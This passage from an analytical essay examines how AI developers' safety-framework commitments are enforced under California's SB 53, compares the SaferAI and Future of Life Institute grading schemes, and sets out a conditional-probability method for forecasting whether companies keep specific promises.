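If companies can be punished only for breaking their own rules, they can protect themselves by writing weaker ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each give outside testers two weeks with a new frontier model. Alder's framework promised at least four weeks with every frontier model, while Birch's promised "appropriate" outside testing. Alder has broken its framework, but Birch can argue that two weeks was appropriate.

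Companies have already taken some care over which promises become legally binding. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote for regulators, and says the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Each company could argue that only the legal document binds it. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the older policies fit this definition. Until a court decides, a grader should check which document contains a promise before treating that promise as a legal duty.

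A company may have innocent reasons for keeping its research policy separate from its legal framework. The policy has to change quickly and may include untested ideas, which makes it a poor legal document. Keeping it separate might even let the company make more ambitious promises in it. But the most ambitious promises, which most need enforcing, would then remain voluntary.

The figures above suggest that California's fines are too small to give companies much reason to be vague. If vague wording cuts the attorney general's chance of winning from 80% to 10%, the expected fine falls from $200,000 to $25,000. That saving of $175,000 hardly matters to a large developer. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the same change in wording would save the developer $262.5 million. So if California raised its fines to the European level but still let companies choose their own promises, precise promises would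 become much riskier.

Vague frameworks also carry legal risks. A framework with almost no detail could fail to meet SB 53's requirement to describe the ten subjects. A company that promises little in its framework but tells customers its models are exceptionally safe could face a deception claim like the one against OpenAI. Companies also wrote vague commitments long before anyone could fine them, so the law can't be the only reason for the hedging in today's frameworks.

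There is also some evidence that these laws have raised the minimum standard. The largest developers' frameworks became fuller as the legal deadlines approached, and SpaceXAI published its model cards with less delay. Other pressures may explain both changes, but we would expect to see them if the law mainly improves compliance with inexpensive duties. The most cautious developers may be promising less than they would without the law.

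Regulators could counter this by setting minimum promises, such as a number of weeks for outside testing, and letting companies add to them. Ziosi writes that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. A less intrusive rule would require companies to state, for each commitment, what evidence would show that they had broken it. Birch could still promise "appropriate" testing, but it would have to say how little testing would count as inappropriate. Legislators could also reduce fines for companies that promptly report their own breaches, so that a company would lose less by writing a precise rule and admitting a breach than by relying on a vague one.

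## How are these judgements turned into grades, and how reliable are they?

Investors and legislators who have looked into one developer's staff, incentives and legal duties still have to compare it with others, usually with grades. A developer's grade depends heavily on what the graders look at. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers with higher grades are more likely to keep their safety commitments.

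### The rubric's six grades

Alaga and colleagues define each grade by how fully a framework meets a criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

| Grade | Meets the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort, given the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully | Marginal | Clearly enough |
| B | Mostly | Minor | Apparently enough |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable | Just short |
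| D | Partially | Major | Not enough |
| E | Minimally | Serious weaknesses | Clearly not enough |
| F | Not at all | Almost everything | Far from enough |

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" recommends grading the seven criteria separately, because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long and a single overall grade would hide too much. The paper includes sample grades, but only for five invented frameworks.

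Two of the three suggested ways to use the rubric are a survey and a Delphi study. In a survey, independent experts (ideally more than 20) grade each framework, and the organisers publish the average and can also report how much the experts disagreed. A Delphi study starts with the same survey. The participants then read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can change their grades. The discussion may correct a misreading, but it may also lead people to defer to the most prominent expert.

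The third method is an audit, in which the graders see confidential information, interview key staff and may watch safety tests. Audits are probably the best method for judging adherence, since much of the evidence is inside the company, but they are slow and depend on the company's cooperation.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge the rubric's limits. Its criteria are hard to measure objectively, so one competent grader might reasonably give a company a D for empowerment while another gives it an E. Few people have the expertise to grade frameworks, and the list of criteria is probably incomplete.

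The rubric also gives every criterion the same weight. Suppose a framework gets an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for the other five. It wouldn't control the risks even if the company followed it perfectly, but if an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, its average is 3.6, between a B and a C.

In a footnote, they suggest multiplying each of the three category scores by a weight, then multiplying the results together. This solves the problem, because a zero in any category makes the total zero. But the weights can't affect the ranking, because together they multiply every company's total by the same amount. A grader who wanted adherence to count for more could square the adherence score instead.

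### Scoring what the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria, which are based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

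Each criterion has a checklist and is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher did the initial assessment of governance and another did the rest. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so readers can see where a score came from.

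In the revised version of the study, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and G42 third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The scores look very low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with practices that older industries took decades to develop.

The governance scores are the most relevant to adherence. Anthropic got 49%, G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, while xAI (16%), Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%) were below the median of 20%. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

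A company that copied the best rule any of the 12 companies had adopted on each governance criterion would score 75% for governance. The same approach would score only 39% for risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most developers haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, developers have less excuse for weak governance than for weak risk analysis.

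The researchers warn that they took the documents at face value, so they may have underrated companies that do more than they publish and overrated companies that make detailed promises and ignore them. For example, xAI got 75% for its commitment to disclose its risk assessments, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic got 75% for outside review, largely because it promised an annual compliance review, but it doesn't seem to have published the results. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, so they include credit for a pause commitment that it has since dropped.

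Close reading does help catch companies that weaken their frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs during the study, and both lost marks on some criteria. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. xAI's final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds.

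### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a broader range of evidence. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

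The previous edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, covered eight companies and used 35 indicators and eight reviewers.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, winter to summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+ to C |
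| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D- to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | F to D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F to F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | Not graded, then F |

Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C. Differences this small mean very little, because two reviewers had left the panel since the winter, one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use.

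The larger changes may partly reflect how open the companies were. Meta answered the institute's survey in the summer but not in the winter, and xAI did the reverse. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence for other indicators.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- in the same period that it dropped its commitment to pause. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also credited Anthropic's framework for its detail and its provisions for outside review. The higher grade may be a fair guide to whether Anthropic will follow its framework, since weaker commitments are easier to keep. But it would be a mistake to read the grade as a sign that Anthropic had become more willing to pause.

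The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades for its AI Safety Index confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D. Publishing the spread of grades, as the GovAI rubric paper suggests for surveys, would make the index more useful.

### Text, disclosure and conduct

SaferAI's study assesses the text of companies' promises, and the White House study by Wang and colleagues assesses what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's index covers both, along with some evidence of conduct, such as how models perform on safety tests, how companies respond to serious incidents, and how they treat whistleblowers.

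Little of that conduct involves promises in a safety framework. A test may show that a model refuses dangerous requests, but not that its developer ran every evaluation it had promised. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could refuse to endorse the call and still keep all its commitments. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and says it couldn't assess what they invest in protecting model weights.

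Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three assessments, though OpenAI came first in the White House study. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the assessments aren't independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the grading. Every grader also has more to give credit for when a company publishes a lot.

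The assessments disagree more about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because its framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's often leaves room for discretion. The institute's index, which also counts research and testing, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Neither ranking shows which company is more likely to follow its framework. Meta's clearer text makes a breach easier to spot, and Google DeepMind's research suggests it has the skills to comply. None of these assessments was an audit, which is the only way to check what either company does in practice.

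### Two commitments graded

Alaga and colleagues designed their rubric to grade whole frameworks, but a forecaster can learn more by grading one commitment at a time. The table gives plausible grades for two very different commitments.

The first promise is that OpenAI will publish a risk tier for every new frontier model. The Midas Project's complaint, which OpenAI disputes, concerns this promise. The second is that Anthropic will protect its model weights from the most capable state attackers. This promise is hypothetical, because Anthropic's current policy doesn't include it.

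| Indicator | OpenAI publishes a tier for every model | Anthropic protects weights from leading states |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A: adding a tier to a system card needs no new science | F: RAND judged it "currently not possible", and nobody is known to have done it |
| Competence | A: OpenAI already tests its models and reports the results | C: Anthropic built its ASL-3 defences, but left test machines online |
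| Resources | A: the work takes a little staff time | D: Anthropic has moved many engineers to security, but publishes no budget |
| Ownership | C: the public framework names two companies, not a person | B: the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the whole policy |
| Incentives | C: skipping it saves little, but a high tier might be awkward to announce | D: the work could delay models for years, and a theft might stay secret |
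| Monitoring | D: OpenAI has published no check that each release has its tiers | C: Anthropic plans central logs, but they may not track this promise |
| Oversight | B: an advisory group and a board committee oversee safety | B: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive Risk Reports |
| Access to resources | B: staff mainly need test results the company already has | D: staff can't get better chips or government vetting on their own |
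| Autonomy | D: leadership can overrule its safety advisers | C: the officer approves releases, but the job went to a head of research |

If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI broke this commitment, the cause was probably a problem with compliance or empowerment, since OpenAI gets three As for feasibility. Perhaps nobody was responsible for checking the paperwork, or leadership preferred not to publish the tiers. If OpenAI is right that it broke no promise, its framework still deserves a lower grade for clarity.

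OpenAI's scores in the SaferAI study fit the first of those explanations. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 90% for its Safety Advisory Group and 90% for board oversight, but zero for internal audit. The group and the board consider whether a model is safe enough to release. Checking that every promised item appears in the published documents is a separate, much more routine job that an internal auditor could do.

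Averaging Anthropic's grades for protecting weights would be misleading, because nobody knows how to keep that promise. On the same scale, with an A counting as 5, the average is 2.6, between a C and a D, which suggests a mediocre but real chance of success. If Anthropic got an A for everything except difficulty, the average would be 4.4, better than a B.

Companies' frameworks give little reason for more optimism. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for describing its security measures, the highest score, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI and zero for xAI. No company got more than 50% for showing that its measures were strong enough to meet its own targets.

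### From grades to a forecast

Multiplying probabilities avoids the problem with averages. A company keeps a commitment if the text still requires it when it falls due, the company is able to do it, and the company then does it. So

*P(kept) = P(stands) × P(able | stands) × P(complies | stands and able)*

where the vertical bar means "given that". The feasibility grades help to estimate the second probability, and the compliance and empowerment grades help with the third. For the first, the best guide is the company's history of amendments, along with how expensive the promise would be to keep.

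The table applies this to the two commitments, treating the second as if Anthropic had made it. All the numbers are invented, and each of the last three rows changes one input.

| Commitment | Text stands | Able, if it stands | Complies, if it stands and the company is able | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every tier | 90% | 99% | 70% | 62% |
| Protect weights from states | 40% | 5% | 80% | 1.6% |
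| Publish every tier, with a check before each release | 90% | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| Protect weights, with perfect compliance | 40% | 5% | 100% | 2% |
| Protect weights, with better technology | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% |

Raising compliance by 20 percentage points makes OpenAI 18 points more likely to keep its commitment, but improves Anthropic's chances by less than half a point. Hiring a compliance officer would therefore make sense for OpenAI but be nearly useless for Anthropic, which better chips and buildings would help far more.

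The same calculation shows how a commitment is likely to fail. In the first row, OpenAI has a 10% chance of dropping the promise and about a 28% chance of leaving it in place but breaking it. A state attorney general enforcing the framework would care mainly about the 28%, but someone relying on OpenAI to publish the tiers should care about the combined 38%.

### Why the probabilities must be conditional

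The three probabilities affect each other, so estimating them separately and multiplying them would be a mistake. Suppose that in 100 possible futures for a difficult commitment, the text stands in 50, the company is able to comply in 40, and it is willing to in 50. Multiplying 50%, 40% and 50% would give a 10% chance that the company keeps the commitment.

But companies tend to drop promises they can't keep. Suppose the text stands in 36 of the 40 futures in which the company is able to comply, and in only 14 of the other 60. The company is then able to comply in 36 of the 50 futures in which the text stands, or 72%. Suppose it is also willing in 27 of those 36, or 75%, because a company that wanted to avoid the work would probably have changed the text. The right calculation is 50% × 72% × 75% = 27%, nearly three times the first answer.

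A promise's survival can also be a sign that the company is less likely than usual to comply, because everyone there may have forgotten about it. If forecasters have already given a company a low chance of complying because it might rewrite the promise, they shouldn't lower that chance again for the same reason.

They also have to decide what "able" means. If the promise is instead to stop work until the weights are safe from states, the chance that the company can keep it is close to 100%, but the chance that it will may be only 5%. With a 40% chance that the text stands, the result is again 2%. This time the obstacle is the company's incentives, and better technology would help by shortening the wait.

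### Checking the forecasts

A letter grade doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so a forecaster should usually start from how often companies have kept similar promises. For example, about 60% of the original Seoul signatories published a framework by roughly the deadline, so 60% might be a reasonable first guess for a promise to publish something new. The forecaster can then adjust that guess for the company's own record and its grades. A difference of one percentage point, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's study, shouldn't change the forecast.

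Stelling and colleagues suggest that future research could test whether companies with stronger written commitments also have better practices. Forecasters can test their own judgement by recording predictions and scoring them later. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the company kept the promise and 0 if it didn't. A 62% forecast that a company will keep its promise scores 0.14 if it does and 0.38 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. It would take a few dozen results to show whether the grades had helped.

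This only works if people agree on what counts as keeping the promise, and OpenAI and its critics disagree about that for risk tiers. A forecaster should therefore write down in advance which document would settle the question and the date by which OpenAI would have to publish it.
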